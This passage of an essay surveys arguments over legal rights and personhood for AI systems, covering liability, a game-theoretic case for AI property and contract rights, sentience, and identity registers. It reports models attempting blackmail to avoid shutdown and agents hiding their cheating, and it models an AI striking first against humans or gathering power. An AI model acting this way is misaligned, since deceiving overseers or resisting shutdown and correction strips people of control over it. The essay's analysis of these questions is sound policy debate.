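Some researchers doubt that training can make an agent reliably law-abiding. In one set of experiments that Arbel and colleagues cite, models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating, which suggests that knowing a rule was not enough to make them follow it. A legal duty would give developers a clear standard to train and test against, even if agents sometimes broke it. But an agent with duties and no property could not compensate the supplier, so the money would have to come from the people behind the agent or from a fund.

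### Rights as a way to avoid conflict

Some writers want AI systems to have rights for reasons unrelated to compensating victims. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the scholars who proposed the A-corp, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving advanced AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs would make humans safer.

They imagine very capable AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. People can switch off or retrain such a system, so it has a reason to strike first. People who expect that have a reason to strike before it does. The numbers below are invented to show the structure of this conflict. Each cell gives the result for humans first, then for the AI.

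| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Humans therefore do better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

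Trade can change this. If each side gains an extra 2 by doing business with the other, holding back is worth 5 to each, more than the 4 from a successful attack. But a human company will not get honest work from an AI that expects to be deleted once the work is finished. The AI needs a contract that a court will enforce and property it can keep. Salib and Goldstein think a law against treating AI cruelly would not have this effect, because it would create no gains from trade.

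The argument shows that trade can make peace possible, but not that peace will follow. In the example, each side still does better by attacking if it expects an attack. Trade also works only while its gains are large compared with what a side would gain by winning. If the AI became so powerful that a successful attack was worth 8 to it, a peace worth 5 would not be enough to keep it from attacking. Salib and Goldstein's reasoning is therefore strongest for AI systems that are roughly as powerful as human institutions.

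Property may also give an AI the means to become that powerful. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that people usually treat an AI's tendency to gather resources as a danger, but they see those resources as something courts can threaten to take away. Both views can be right, depending on how much an AI owns. They also list AI oligarchy and the gradual loss of human power among the objections they have to answer.

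A developer could try making promises to AI systems without the law giving those systems new rights. In November 2025, Anthropic said it would preserve the weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) of the models it had publicly released. Arbel and colleagues point out that such a promise can persuade an AI to accept shutdown only if the preserved copy shares that AI's goals. A company can also break a promise that nobody can enforce, which is why Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have legal rights.

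*Personhood for digital minds is good*, a LessWrong post, also argues that if a few companies or governments own all the most capable AI systems, they may be able to impose their will on everyone else, and that AI systems able to trade for themselves would spread that power more widely. They might, but only if they were genuinely independent of the firms that trained them. A company that secretly controlled a million AI persons would have more power than before, and that power would be harder to see.

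### If an AI might be sentient

The other main argument for rights is that an AI might have feelings. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, thinks AI systems may deserve moral consideration even if nobody can prove that they are sentient. The LessWrong post makes the same appeal to caution, that it is safer to assume something matters than that it does not.

That principle is reasonable when the precaution is a small burden. Keeping a copy of a retired model costs a company little, but refusing to correct a dangerous model because it might object could cause great harm. A small chance of sentience would therefore justify the first precaution much more easily than the second.

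In a September 2026 essay described by Lopez, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, warned against the idea of model welfare. He said companies should avoid the problem by building AI to remain a tool that never comes to think of itself as more. Lopez disagrees with much of this but accepts that training AI to believe it is conscious helps nobody. Suleyman's advice would reduce the number of machines that claim to have feelings, but it would not show whether machines that make no such claim have them.

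Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argued that the moral interests AI personhood might protect are too uncertain to outweigh the difficulty of holding electronic persons to account. Their argument is stronger against full personhood than against basic protection. Anti-cruelty laws protect animals without letting them own companies, and legislators could forbid some treatment of AI systems in the same way. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose would give a sentient AI little protection, since the right to sign a contract does not stop anyone from mistreating it.

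Any protection for AI systems would require someone to decide how many beings it covers. If the assistant with 17 copies of itself is sentient, it and its copies might count as one being or 18. The number matters little for a rule against cruelty, but it would matter a great deal if each copy could vote or claim a share of an inheritance.

### Rights and duties one at a time

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a set of obligations that communities put together for practical purposes, and suggest giving each kind of AI only the useful ones. An ownerless trading agent might resemble the ship, with assets that a court can seize. An AI that had preserved a small community's language and history for generations might resemble the Whanganui River, with people who owe it care. One combination they describe is "sanctionability without suffrage", in which an AI could face penalties without getting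 a vote.

They also insist that any such AI needs an address, a stable identity through which people can contact it and hold it to its obligations. Just as a company has a registered office, an AI might have an entry in a register or a cryptographic identifier. Rajagopalan wants a similar register, but she would use it to trace an AI back to a human being, while Leibo and colleagues want it to work even when there is none.

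Legal personhood for AI has a practical attraction because the law already gives companies, children and rivers different mixtures of rights and duties. But *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, observes that the classic 1972 argument for giving trees legal rights relied on the example of companies. Trees and companies may therefore be largely the same precedent for AI, rather than two separate ones.

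Alexander, Simon and Pinard think that mixing rights and duties freely would confuse two kinds of legal person. Companies are fictional persons. They exist only because the law creates them, and they organise relations among people who already exist. Human beings are natural persons, whom the law recognises because of what they are. The three say that even with a river, the legal person is strictly an organisation of people with duties towards the river, since a parliament can abolish the organisation by law, but not the river.

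Alexander, Simon and Pinard argue that corporate personhood suits an AI system badly, because the AI would not be standing in for a group of people. If a future system were advanced and distinct enough to count as a person, they think the better model would be what international lawyers call legal identity, the recognition a human being gets through birth registration. It brings rights such as due process and freedom from slavery. They do not suggest this for every AI system, and they accept that courts may be able to manage today's cases while treating AI as an object. They expect this to become harder later, for instance when people want to marry a companion robot, leave it money or set it free.

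Their objection is strongest against an entity that is supposed to have interests of its own, and much weaker against an A-corp, which has human owners and so resembles an ordinary company with unusual managers. Legal identity would also be a drastic remedy for a compensation problem, because a system with a right to freedom from slavery could have no owner, and the supplier would again need to find someone who could pay.
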